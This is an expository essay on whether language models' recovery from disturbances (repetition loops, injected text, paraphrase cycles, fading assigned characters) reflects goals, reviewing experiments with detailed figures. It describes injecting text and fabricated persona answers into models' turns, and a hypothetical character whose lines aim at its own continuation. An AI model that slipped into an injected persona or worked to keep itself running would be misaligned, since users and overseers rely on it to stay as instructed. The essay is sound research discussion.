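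When GPT-2 and Pythia-160M wrote freely for 200 tokens at temperature 0.3, 68 and 74 per cent of their texts, respectively, ended in a loop. The figures fell to 27 and 48 per cent at 0.5, and no text ended in a loop at 0.9 or above. The typical final gap was 3.0 in the smallest Pythia model that Farid tested and 4.8 in one 14 times as large. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that larger models took longer to fall into loops, so a larger model may be harder to trap in a loop and also harder to free from one.

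Sampling software can remove the exits from a loop. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set threshold, such as 90 per cent, and discards the rest. At that threshold, if the token that continues the loop has a probability of 90 per cent or more, it is the only one left. When this holds at every token of the phrase, the model cannot leave the loop. Chen and Wang found that under top-p sampling, between 71 and 100 per cent of their test passages, depending on the model, had no exit throughout the last ten copies measured. Every passage kept an exit under plain sampling, which discards nothing. A loop may therefore last for hundreds of cycles because of a sampling setting.

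### Staying in a loop and returning to it

A loop that is hard to leave may still be unlikely to resume after it is broken. A marble in a small pit at the top of a hill may stay there through many gentle knocks, but a knock that lifts it out sends it down the hillside. The escape law describes only how hard the loop is to leave. Chen and Wang's measure of survival also stops at the first token that departs from the loop, so it does not record whether the text later returns to it.

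The copying mechanism gives a reason to expect the loop to resume after a disturbance. Suppose the context holds twenty copies of the crater sentence, about 280 tokens in total, and the word "purple" is forced into the next copy, so that it begins "The South Crater is purple". No earlier text shows what follows "purple", so the most direct cue for copying is gone, but the twenty copies are still in the context. In each of them "is" comes two places before "on", and Yan and colleagues found that a pair of tokens gains strength even when unrelated tokens come between them, so "is" may still make "on" more likely after "purple". If the model finishes the sentence some other way, the next one may well begin with "The", and every sentence in the recent text that begins with "The" continues with "South". Each token the model then copies lengthens the match with the earlier copies and makes the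 next token easier to copy.

*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) comes closest to a direct observation. Ono Filho gave a model one opening sentence and made it continue for 4,500 tokens without letting it end the text. The writing usually degenerated within a few hundred tokens, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. During early trials, he inserted new sentences to change the subject. When the context already held 3,000 tokens of boilerplate, such as website footers, the text went back to its earlier pattern within about twenty tokens of every insertion. An insertion took effect only if the software also cleared most of the old text from the context. The copying account predicts this, but the evidence is a remark about preliminary trials, with no counts, and boilerplate need not repeat word for word.

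In his main experiments, Ono Filho inserted a change of subject every 150 or 300 tokens, so the model had less time to build up a long run of copies. An AI judge, scoring passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, gave uninterrupted text an average of 0.45 and interrupted text about 2.5. These experiments are harder to interpret because he used the same four inserted sentences in rotation, and the model tended to follow each one with whatever it had written after that sentence the last time. The inserted sentences had become part of a longer loop. At these intervals, between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages he checked were mostly copies of earlier text, but none were when the software cleared the context at every insertion.

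Farid tried two ways of breaking loops in GPT-2. In the first, the software raised the temperature for one cycle whenever it detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, the share of texts that ended in an exact loop fell from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still more repetitive than nearly all human writing. These figures do not show how often loops returned, because the software raised the temperature again each time one re-formed. In the second method, the software deleted the loop back to its first token and blocked that token from the same position. No exact loops remained, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. Farid concludes that the context traps the model, not the sampling. The second result fits this conclusion poorly, since the software had deleted the repeated copies from the context. It suggests that GPT-2 at a low temperature readily starts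 repeating something new.

In one run at temperature 0.55, GPT-2 entered two loops, stayed in each for over a hundred tokens and left both. The repeated text was in the context each time, so its presence does not make a return to the loop certain.

None of these experiments forces one foreign token into an established word-for-word loop and counts how often the loop resumes. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) varies the amount of injected text, but its loops run over 30 steps, each longer than a token. The return after a foreign token is therefore a prediction. An experimenter could easily test it by forcing the same token into the text after 2, 5 and 20 copies and sampling a few hundred continuations of each. If copying is responsible, the loop should resume more often when there are more copies, and hardly ever when the experimenter deletes the copies but leaves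 the foreign token in.

### Why the loop has no goal

If the prediction is right, a repetition loop is persistent in the philosophers' sense, and it may return by different routes depending on which word was forced in. Yet we can explain the loop without assuming that the model is trying to reach any state. Copies in the context make another copy more likely, and each new copy strengthens the effect. This is positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside in 1943 because it amplifies a signal without correcting anything.

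Nothing marks out the repeated sentence in advance. The crater sentence became the loop because the model happened to write it twice. Xu and colleagues could have fed their model a sentence about railways a hundred times and seen its probability rise in the same way. Random strings of tokens also become more probable when repeated, and it is hard to think of a purpose they would serve.

A critic could reply that the text does get closer to the loop with every cycle, just as a heated room gets closer to its setting. Suppose a sentence starts with a 10 per cent chance of being repeated and each copy doubles the odds. The chance that it is not repeated then runs 0.90, 0.82, 0.69, 0.53, 0.36, 0.22, 0.12, 0.066, 0.034, 0.017. By the end it is almost halving at each step, as the heated room's temperature gap did. Nobody could tell from the last few figures alone which process produced them.

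The earlier figures differ from the heater's. The heater corrects most when the gap is largest, whereas the first copy in this example closes only 0.08 of a shortfall of 0.90, and the fourth closes twice as much. This difference is a poor test in practice, because in real models the first few copies often have a large effect.

A better way to tell the two processes apart is to compare what they respond to. A thermostat compares a reading with a setting, and the heater works harder the colder the room is. The copying circuit makes no such comparison. It finds the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and raises that token's score, whether or not the text has just left the loop. Inserting a word from outside the loop doesn't strengthen the pull back. If anything, it should weaken it, because less of the recent text matches the earlier copies, and a long passage from outside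 the loop should weaken it further.

Replacing all the copies with copies of another sentence would produce a loop of that sentence, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature of a room, so perhaps the copies are the loop's setting. But everything the model writes becomes part of this supposed setting, whereas opening a window doesn't move a thermostat's dial. A comparable heater would take its setting from the room's average temperature over the past hour, so if the room had been at 12 °C for long enough, the setting would be 12 °C. Saying that this heater aims at 12 °C adds nothing to saying that it carries on as before.

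A repetition loop resembles Barandiaran and Rama's ball, which reshapes the elastic blanket under it, because each copy of the crater sentence makes the text more likely to stay in the loop. But the loop doesn't meet their requirement of meaningful termination, since no copy counts as a success or a failure and the model continues in the same way after each one.

Loops in reasoning models are a harder case for the argument, because the repeated words can express a goal. Duan and colleagues found that loops of statements tend to start when a model cannot solve a problem and keeps trying again, with sentences that begin "But" or "Wait". The character in the text is plainly trying to find an answer, which may well explain how the loop begins. It does not explain why the loop is still going at the fiftieth copy, when the text introduces another attempt but repeats the last one word for word,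 whatever that attempt produced. The character's goal would explain a change of method, or giving up, at least as well as it explains the repetition.

The case is less clear when the wording varies. Farid tested a small reasoning model on school mathematics at temperature 0.2. In 13 of 18 attempts, it kept returning to the same step and checking it in slightly different words until it ran out of space. None of these attempts became an exact loop. Copying could explain the returns, but so could an unfinished attempt to get the step right. We cannot tell which from the outputs, so the exact loop is the better standard case.

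It also supplies the probability of a return when there is no goal, which the odds calculation needs. That probability should be high whenever the text goes back to words the context already contains many times. If the detective's name appears on all twenty pages so far, finding only her name on the next page is weak evidence that anything was working to bring her back. A bribe to the ship's mate is better evidence, because the earlier pages contain no bribe to copy. It is still not conclusive, because models pick up patterns as well as words. If she has already talked her way out of trouble six times in the story, a seventh escape is more likely, even if its details are new.

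## Measuring recovery after text is injected into a generation

To measure recovery, an experimenter has to know where a text was before an injection, where it went afterwards, and where it would have gone undisturbed. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Pawel Kaplanski tracks all three in 30-step runs of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 of undisclosed size. At each step, the software gives the model the text so far, and the model continues it by up to 120 tokens, or about 600 characters. A run tends to settle into a manner of writing, such as that of a sentimental story or a technical tutorial, but unlike a repetition loop, it need not repeat any words.

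### An injection, step by step

Each run starts from a short opening, such as a philosophical question or a request for practical advice, and continues undisturbed for 15 steps. The software then replaces the model's next output with text from late in another run. Kaplanski chose this source so that the text would resemble something the model might have written at that point, and adjusted the length, or "dose", to between 5 and 400 tokens. The model continues from there for the remaining 14 steps.

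A text that recovers rarely returns to the same words, so Kaplanski compared passages with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and gives similar passages similar lists. He applied it to the last 4,000 characters of the text at every step, and an algorithm sorted the passages from all the runs into 12 clusters. A run's state is the cluster that contains its latest passage.

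A run has moved if its cluster just after the injection differs from its cluster just before. A run that moved has returned if it ends in the cluster it occupied before the injection, and otherwise it has stayed away. Runs that stay away may end in the cluster they first moved to or in a third one.

Each disturbed run is paired with two undisturbed runs that have the same opening and settings. The first shows where the disturbed run might have ended without the injection. Comparing the first with the second shows how much two undisturbed runs differ from each other.

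### How often undisturbed twins differ

In 600 comparisons, undisturbed twins ended in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time. This rate is the stochastic floor, which comes from random sampling alone, here at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows results for some of the doses, with 200 runs at each.

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the twin | Excess over the floor, in points | Moved and ended in the first new cluster |
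|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51% | 16.3 | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28.3 | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27.3 | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32.3 | 16% |

Half the runs end in a different cluster from their twins once the injected text reaches about 40 tokens, or two sentences. About 35 in every 100 runs would have done so without the injection, so it accounts for only about 15 in every 100.

The 40-token figure is also imprecise. Kaplanski estimated it in three ways and got 36, 41 and 52, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 242. The interval is wide because the openings came from only five families, which responded differently from one another. In a smaller trial, injecting 200 tokens changed the end state of nine out of ten philosophical runs but three out of ten creative ones.

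Subtracting the floor can make an effect look smaller than it is. The excess cannot exceed 65 points, because 35 per cent of the pairs differ without any injection. At 400 tokens the excess is 32 points, so the injection separated about half of the pairs that would otherwise have matched, assuming that it never made a pair match that would otherwise have differed.

The content of the injected text matters at least as much as its length. In trials with 50 runs per condition, text from another run changed 54 per cent of end states. An off-topic encyclopedia-style paragraph changed 24 per cent and a string of random English words changed 18 per cent, which is no more than chance would produce. Testing the loop only with random words would therefore suggest that it recovers from nearly everything.

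### One set of runs, several answers

Of the 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 134 ended in a different cluster from their twins, but only 69 had moved just after the injection. Of those 69, 13 returned, 32 ended in the cluster they had first moved to, and 24 ended in a third. So at least 65 runs ended in a different cluster from their twins without having moved just after the injection. In each of these cases, either the run or its twin must have drifted at some other time.

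The same experiment can thus be said to have redirected 67 per cent of the runs, or 28 per cent if we count only those that moved and stayed away, or 16 per cent if they also had to end in the first new cluster. (Kaplanski elsewhere gives 36 per cent for runs that moved and stayed away. That figure cannot come from the same set of clusters, because only 34.5 per cent of the runs moved at all.)

The figure also depends on how the outputs are clustered and embedded. It falls from 16 per cent with 12 clusters to 10 per cent with four, and is 39.5 per cent with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. If the embedding model is given only the latest output instead of the last six or seven together, the figure is 27 per cent. In undisturbed runs, the automatic algorithm found only one or two large clusters, so some of the 12 may be parts of a single basin, and a run that moved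 between those parts would not have left the basin.

Of the 69 runs that moved, 13 (19 per cent) returned. To judge whether that is high, we would need to know how often an undisturbed run drifts out of its cluster and back over the same number of steps. The floor for twins does not measure this, because it compares two runs at the end rather than one run at different steps.

These runs did not clearly become harder to divert as they went on, whereas a repetition loop becomes harder to leave with each repetition. An injection of 200 tokens changed the end state in 60 per cent of runs when made at step 5, 54 per cent at step 15 and 62 per cent at step 25. The comparison is not quite fair, because a run disturbed at step 25 has only four steps left to recover.

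### Recovery by forgetting

In all these runs, the software gave the model only the last 12,000 characters of text, so it began dropping the oldest part at around step 20. This can produce a false recovery. Once the model's input no longer contains the injected text, the model may go back to writing as it did before, even though nothing opposed the disturbance.

Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a memory large enough to hold the full history, and added larger doses.

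| Injected tokens | Moved | Moved and stayed away | Moved and ended in the first new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With full history, the rate of lasting departure passes 50 per cent near 400 tokens and reaches 75 to 80 per cent by 1,500. The dip at 2,000 tokens in the last column mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, so it is probably due to when he measured them.

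Kaplanski attributes the lower figures under the short memory to forgetting, and estimates that the injected text drops out after 10 to 15 steps. But by his own numbers, a 400-token injection is still entirely in memory when the run ends. It takes up about 1,600 characters, and the 14 outputs after it add about 8,400, so all of it is within the last 12,000 characters. By the end of the run, the model has instead lost most of the text from before the injection.

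The two sets of runs also differ from the moment of the injection, before the software has dropped anything. With the short memory 34.5 per cent of the runs moved, and with the full memory 68 per cent did. A similar share of the moved runs returned, 19 per cent with the short memory and 22 per cent with the full memory. Lasting departure was therefore more common with the full memory because more runs counted as moved, which may be because the clusters differed between the two experiments.

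Any system that trims or summarises its context can still show false recovery because the injected text has dropped out of that context. To test for this here, an experimenter would have to continue the runs well past step 35, when the injected text would be gone, and check whether returns become more common just after that step.

### Repeated and varied injections

The largest doses were longer than any single output, so Kaplanski joined pieces from different runs, six for a dose of 1,500 tokens and 12 for 3,000. To test whether the mixture mattered, he also filled the same lengths with one piece repeated, in 50 runs per dose. Between 74 and 79 per cent of runs moved and stayed away with varied text, compared with 54 to 58 per cent with repeated text. Kaplanski suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer single signal to recover from.

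The higher recovery rate after repeated text is surprising, because in repetition loops extra copies make a model more likely to continue the repeated text. However, the difference may arise because varied text, which contains pieces from several runs, leads the runs to different clusters. The share of runs that ended in the first new cluster was similar for both kinds of text, at 32 to 44 per cent for repeated text and 32 to 51 per cent for varied text. Most of the difference in recovery came from runs that ended in a third cluster. The experiment does not show whether repetition helps runs recover or varied text scatters them.

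### Overwriting the whole state

Some loops keep only the model's latest output. Kaplanski tested one in which the model paraphrases that output at each step, and another in which it summarises and then negates it. These loops looked extremely fragile, because 94 to 100 per cent of the runs ended in a different cluster from their twins after he injected text, even when the text was a string of random words.

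But the injected text had replaced the only text the loop carried forward. From then on, the model paraphrased a different passage and had no access to the earlier one. In a second version, the software included the injected text in the model's input for one step, then removed it and kept the model's own output as usual. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a different cluster after injections of 80 and 200 tokens, with 50 runs in each condition.

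| Loop | Injected text takes the place of an output | Model sees the text for one step only |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, keeping earlier text | 54% and 70% | 40% and 36% |
| Paraphrase, keeping the latest output | 92% and 98% | 32% and 18% |
| Summarise and negate, keeping the latest output | 90% and 92% | 18% and 12% |

The loops that looked most fragile were the least affected once the injection no longer erased their state. Kaplanski notes that their rates in the second version are near or below the stochastic floor, but he measured that floor in the loop that keeps its earlier text, and the other loops may have different floors.

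The square-root program recovers from this kind of overwriting because its rule determines the answer, whereas the instruction to paraphrase does not determine which passage to paraphrase. If the loop does not return after overwriting, this therefore shows only that it stored its destination in the part the experimenter replaced.

All these figures come from gpt-4o-mini. On gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, text from another run also changed more end states than random words did (38 per cent versus 18 per cent). Kaplanski did not repeat the dose and memory measurements on that model.

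Some newer models also settle into characteristic states. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports 20-turn debates between copies of the same model. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and each model's final turns fell in a distinct region, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each continually influenced the other. Claude Haiku changed its partners more than they changed it, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to move. These experiments did not inject text, so they don't measure how well the models recover.

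### Paraphrases that return to two forms

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models soon settled into alternating between two versions. In one series, the model called the US Senate filibuster "a safeguard to prevent" something in one round, "a protection to stop" it in the next, and then a safeguard again.

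They measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. If d is the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the other, then

periodicity = 1 − average d(version n, version n − 2)

A score of 1 means that every version repeats the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.86, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.60. The models were at most about a year old when the paper appeared in early 2025, but they are now well behind the best.

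Neither changing the instruction at random each round nor switching between four models stopped the alternation. A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted until the text turned into nonsense. Wang and colleagues also altered 5 per cent of the text after every round. Swapping words lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and synonym replacement lowered it only to 0.73. The 5 per cent edit alone could account for much of the drop with synonyms.

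Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, but it cannot work in the same way as a repetition loop, because the model is given only the latest version and its context contains no copy of the one before. A simpler account is that each of the two wordings is the model's most likely paraphrase of the other. When the team also gave the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the output cycled through three wordings.

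People who paraphrase a text many times presumably want variety, but the loop returns to the same two wordings even when somebody disturbs it in every round. In each round, the model still follows the instruction to reword the text it is given. It cannot pursue variety across the whole series because it cannot see the earlier versions. An instruction that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score for GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.67 but did not end the cycle.

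### When the wrong answer is harder to leave

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) compares recovery from right and wrong answers. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of the prompts produced both right and wrong answers. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw but more often named Yangon, the former capital.

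Akarlar injected internal activations rather than words. He copied them at one layer and one step from a wrong run into a right run of the same prompt, and then did the reverse. He ran 24 trials for each of the network's 28 layers, using eight prompts. Activations from a wrong run turned a right answer wrong in 68.5 per cent of trials on average across the layers, and in 87.5 per cent at most. Activations from a right run corrected a wrong answer in 16 per cent on average, and in 33.3 per cent at most. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

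Part of the difference may only reflect how often the model is wrong. Across the 27 prompts, more than half of its undisturbed answers were wrong and about a third were right. For the prompts in the swapping experiment, only 10.4 per cent of fresh attempts were right. A useful control would copy activations from one right run into another and count how often the answer still goes wrong. Akarlar reports the equivalent control for wrong runs, in which 12.5 per cent became right.

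He also found that corrections rose from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent when he replaced activations at four successive steps instead of one. He takes this as a sign that leaving the wrong answer requires sustained pressure. But the same one-step replacement at the same layer gave 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2 per cent in different parts of the study. Each figure comes from 24 trials, so chance could explain much of the rise.

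If the asymmetry is real, this model's most stable state was the one a person asking it a question would least want. Together with the paraphrasing cycles, this is evidence that how strongly a system recovers need not reflect what it is supposed to achieve.

Recovery can also favour the right answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) while they worked on mathematics, science and logic problems. The interruptions included random characters, an unrelated encyclopedia passage, a false mathematical fact and a wrong step. The models continued each interrupted text eight times, and in most conditions a majority of the eight continuations nearly always reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early interruptions did more harm than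 late ones. Random characters and other irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

The team used only problems that every model had already solved, so a right answer was likely from the start. The question also stayed in the context, so a model could start again from it without returning to its earlier reasoning. Even so, these recoveries look more like goal pursuit than a repetition loop does, because the models did extra work and still reached the answer.

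The models' recovery depended partly on wording. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and made the answers less accurate, while several of the more disruptive changes prompted such expressions and were followed by recovery. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect. Models often failed to correct an error that researchers had placed in their own output, although they corrected the same error when it came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure by 89.3 per cent on average, so a model that does not recover may still be able to.

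## Injecting text into a character's turn

When a text has a speaker, recovery can mean that the original speaker returns, which is more definite than a return to the same cluster of passages. Suppose a model is playing the harbour-town detective, and a user has been questioning her about the case for several pages. Partway through one of her answers, the software inserts forty tokens in the voice of a cheerful tax adviser, and the model continues from there. Judges who see only the later paragraphs then mark who is speaking in each. The experimenter varies the length of the conversation before the insertion and the number of inserted tokens, and runs undisturbed twins to measure the stochastic floor, since the model may drop the character even without an insertion.

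No published study appears to have injected text into an assigned character's turn and tested whether the character recovers. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It put opinions into the default Assistant's turn and scored whether the Assistant went back to its own. Other studies have followed assigned characters through long conversations but injected no text, and some have injected text into models that had no assigned character.

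### Working out who is speaking

A character's recovery from injected text can also be explained without goals. To predict the next word of a conversation, a network needs some estimate of who is speaking, and all the text so far is evidence for that estimate. Several pages of a detective's dialogue outweigh one stray remark about tax. The most likely continuation is therefore that the character goes back to talking like a detective, perhaps after apologising for the lapse.

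The odds calculation for goals works for speakers too, and it is easiest in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Suppose each earlier token adds 0.2 to the log-odds that the detective is speaking, and each injected token subtracts 0.5. With h earlier tokens and n injected ones,

log-odds = 0.2h − 0.5n

After 200 tokens in the detective's voice, the log-odds favoring her are +40. Twenty injected tokens lower them to +30, still about ten trillion to one, and the detective returns. At 80 injected tokens the log-odds are zero, and beyond 80 the tax adviser is the more likely speaker.

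The probability that the detective is speaking falls abruptly, from 88 per cent with 76 injected tokens to 12 per cent with 84. The next few words then add evidence for whichever speaker produces them, as each repetition of a sentence does in a loop. If an experimenter plotted how often the detective returned against the number of injected tokens, the result would look much like that for a marble near the rim of a bowl, where a slightly harder push sends it over the edge.

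The threshold is 0.4h, so it grows with the length of the history. But odds of ten trillion to one are a sign that the example is too simple. Neighbouring words largely repeat the same evidence, so the two-hundredth token in the detective's voice should add less than the second.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula that allows for this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. The fabricated answers were in the Assistant's turns, so they amount to a rising dose of out-of-character text. The log-odds of the new persona followed

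log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of fabricated answers, b is the starting value, which is negative for personas that training discourages, and m is the strength of any activation steering. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and a positive α means each further example adds less evidence. The model kept giving its usual answers through the first few examples, then switched quickly around the point where the sum crosses zero. The formula's predictions of that point correlated at 0.97 with the observed values. Steering the model away from the persona lowered the sum by a constant amount, so it took more examples to reach zero. A longer history in character should also increase the number of examples needed.

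Bigelow and colleagues did not put a long in-character conversation before the fabricated answers, so their results do not show how fast a character's own history builds up. The table shows how many injected tokens would be needed to outweigh the detective's history under three assumptions, all of which give the detective +40 after 200 tokens. Injected tokens keep their full weight of 0.5.

| Earlier tokens | Every token counts equally | Evidence grows as the square root | Evidence stops growing at 200 tokens |
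|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 800 | 320 | 160 | 80 |

The right column may depend on the model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied coin tosses, where the correct weight of evidence is known exactly. They showed models a record of tosses, added new ones, and worked out how many new tosses the old record was worth. For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses is worth 64. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, the record was worth 17, and lengthening a record beyond 32 tosses added hardly any weight. A record was worth between 3 and 7 tosses in Qwen3-8B, whatever its length, and about a third of its length in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which gave their estimates in ordinary replies, weighed 64 tosses at close to 64. If evidence about speakers behaves like evidence about coins, a longer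 history would protect a character in some models and make little difference in others.

The layout of the text also mattered. Sixteen new tosses affected the next prediction when they were on their own line, but had almost no effect when they continued the line of old tosses. Similarly, words injected in the middle of the detective's sentence might have less effect than the same words in a new paragraph.

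### A character that works to stay

Now suppose that the detective's lines are aimed at keeping her in the conversation. She should still return after a short injection, and more reliably after a long history, which gives her more unfinished business and more people to call on. She should still fail to return after a long enough injection, because she gets no lines once the tax adviser is the likelier speaker. She should also fail to return if the earlier pages are deleted. Speaker inference and a goal of self-continuation both predict these results, so a threshold that rises with the length of the history would be poor evidence for either over the other.

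The two explanations predict different outcomes when the injected text sounds like the character but ends her part. Suppose the injected lines have her hand over the case, in her usual dry manner, and say goodbye to the user. These lines are no evidence of a different speaker, so under speaker inference there is nothing to recover from, and the conversation should wind down. If her lines instead depend on whether she goes on being written, she should find a reason to stay.

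Fictional detectives who resign usually return soon afterwards, and a model's training data will include many of them. A lighthouse keeper who has spent twenty pages longing for retirement would make a better subject. If he also found a reason to stay, and found another when the experimenter removed the first, it would be hard to explain his behaviour as the model's inference about what sort of man he is.

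### Which character comes back

A judge who asks only whether the tax adviser has gone may wrongly conclude that the detective has returned. The new speaker could instead be the default Assistant, politely answering questions about a harbour.

Fraile Navarro (2026) reports a similar case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* An AI agent called Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automated check-in messages between conversations. One day it answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The conversation itself was intact, but the software had included the description of Paul in the opening instructions only when the session began, not when it resumed.

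Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. Without the description on resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong after 1 to 15 check-ins, compared with none of 20 when the software supplied it every time. All ten sessions with only one check-in went wrong. But after a chat with a person that was full of details about Paul, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions without the description. Both results are consistent with speaker inference, because the remaining instructions described a different assistant and an automated check-in contains few details about Paul, unlike the personal chat.

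After a failure, the user could object, and in 13 of 37 sessions the agent then resumed an ordinary conversation, which most measures would count as recovery. In a separate set of trials, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul and the rest identified themselves as Claude, so most had recovered the manner of the conversation but not the character. All 17 agents that had kept the description still spoke as Paul. (The answers to this question were scored with a scheme devised after the original one proved ambiguous. The original gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

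Assigned characters can also fade without any injected text or software fault. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. They asked a set of test questions at ten points, and the answers became less like the character and more like those of the same model with no role. By the last round, the word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41 per cent. The conversations were well within the models' memory limits, so the software had not dropped the description of the role. The characters also faded in larger models, though less.

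This is a problem for the worked example, in which every line from Lestat should strengthen the inference that Lestat is speaking. The kind of conversation may partly explain it. The characters faded faster when users asked for things like shortbread recipes than when users interviewed them about their lives. A character's shortbread recipe looks much like any other, so each useful answer may be evidence for the default Assistant. That doesn't explain why characters also faded in the interviews. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character, so habits from training take over.

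Written descriptions worked better in *ANIMASK* (2026), where models act out characters in simulated stories. It reports average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 for fit with the character's knowledge, relationships and traits, and these scores did not typically decline over a whole story for any of the six models. When the researchers withheld the description, the model at first inferred the character from the scenes so far, but its fit declined as the transcript grew. More history helps only if it is in character, and a likely reason for the decline is that the model increasingly inferred the character from its own slightly wrong lines, like the heater that takes its setting from the room's recent temperature.

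The default Assistant also drifts, which is a reason to doubt that the fading is a slow return to it, with the Assistant at the bottom of the bowl. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared three open models' average internal activations when they spoke as themselves and when they played any of 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, and a reply's position along it measures how Assistant-like the model's state is. They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI, although nobody had asked them to play a role.

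The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation. A marble's next position, by contrast, depends heavily on its present one. If a model drifts during an hour of philosophy and becomes an ordinary Assistant again when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet, the request alone may explain the return.

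The team also added a correction that measured, at each token, how far the activations lay along the Assistant direction and made up any shortfall from a fixed minimum. This reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. The correction resembles a thermostat much more closely than the drifting persona does, because it compares a measurement with a setting and responds to the difference.

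The idea that some characters are attractors goes back at least to a 2023 LessWrong post about the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game villain. The post argued that a polite character can turn out to be a villain in disguise more easily than a villain can turn out to have been sincerely polite, because villains are often polite when it suits them. A text should therefore tend to settle on a villain and stay there. This argument is also about inferring who is speaking, and doesn't require the villain to want anything. But it overstates how hard it is to get back to a sincere character. Suppose one threat adds 5 to the log-odds that the speaker is a villain, and a villain says something openly villainous in one line out of twenty. A sincere speaker is then slightly more likely than a villain to produce each polite line, and about 98 polite lines in a row would cancel the effect of the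 threat.

Researchers still talk about attractors in models' conversations. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90 per cent of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. That end state is neither an assigned character nor the Assistant most users would recognise. So the statement that a model "went back to its default" is incomplete unless it specifies which default and who the model was talking to.

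### Noticing text that is not its own

A system has to detect a disturbance to correct it in the way a thermostat does. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of detection in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on text they had written than on other text. When five such models read their own and one another's answers to the same questions, each was least uncertain about its own. This also held when all five were playing pirates. The difference in entropy was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with model size.

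They then tested what happens when a model's opening words do not match what it was going to write about. An assistant model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting tends to settle on a topic before its first word. The researchers took the opening "Haggis is" from an answer to a direct question about haggis and put it at the start of the answer to the open question. Entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same opening followed the question about haggis. This held for all eight subjects they tried, from sports to philosophers. The effect reversed in the model before its assistant training, perhaps because any topic narrows down an open question.

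Higher entropy means that the disturbance has changed the model's predictions, but it doesn't indicate what to change in response. A wider spread of probabilities makes it easier to leave the subject of haggis, but it makes switching to cheese as easy as switching to the dish the model would have chosen. Entropy would also be a poor measure of recovery, because a model that stays on the subject of haggis can become confident again without returning to its own choice.

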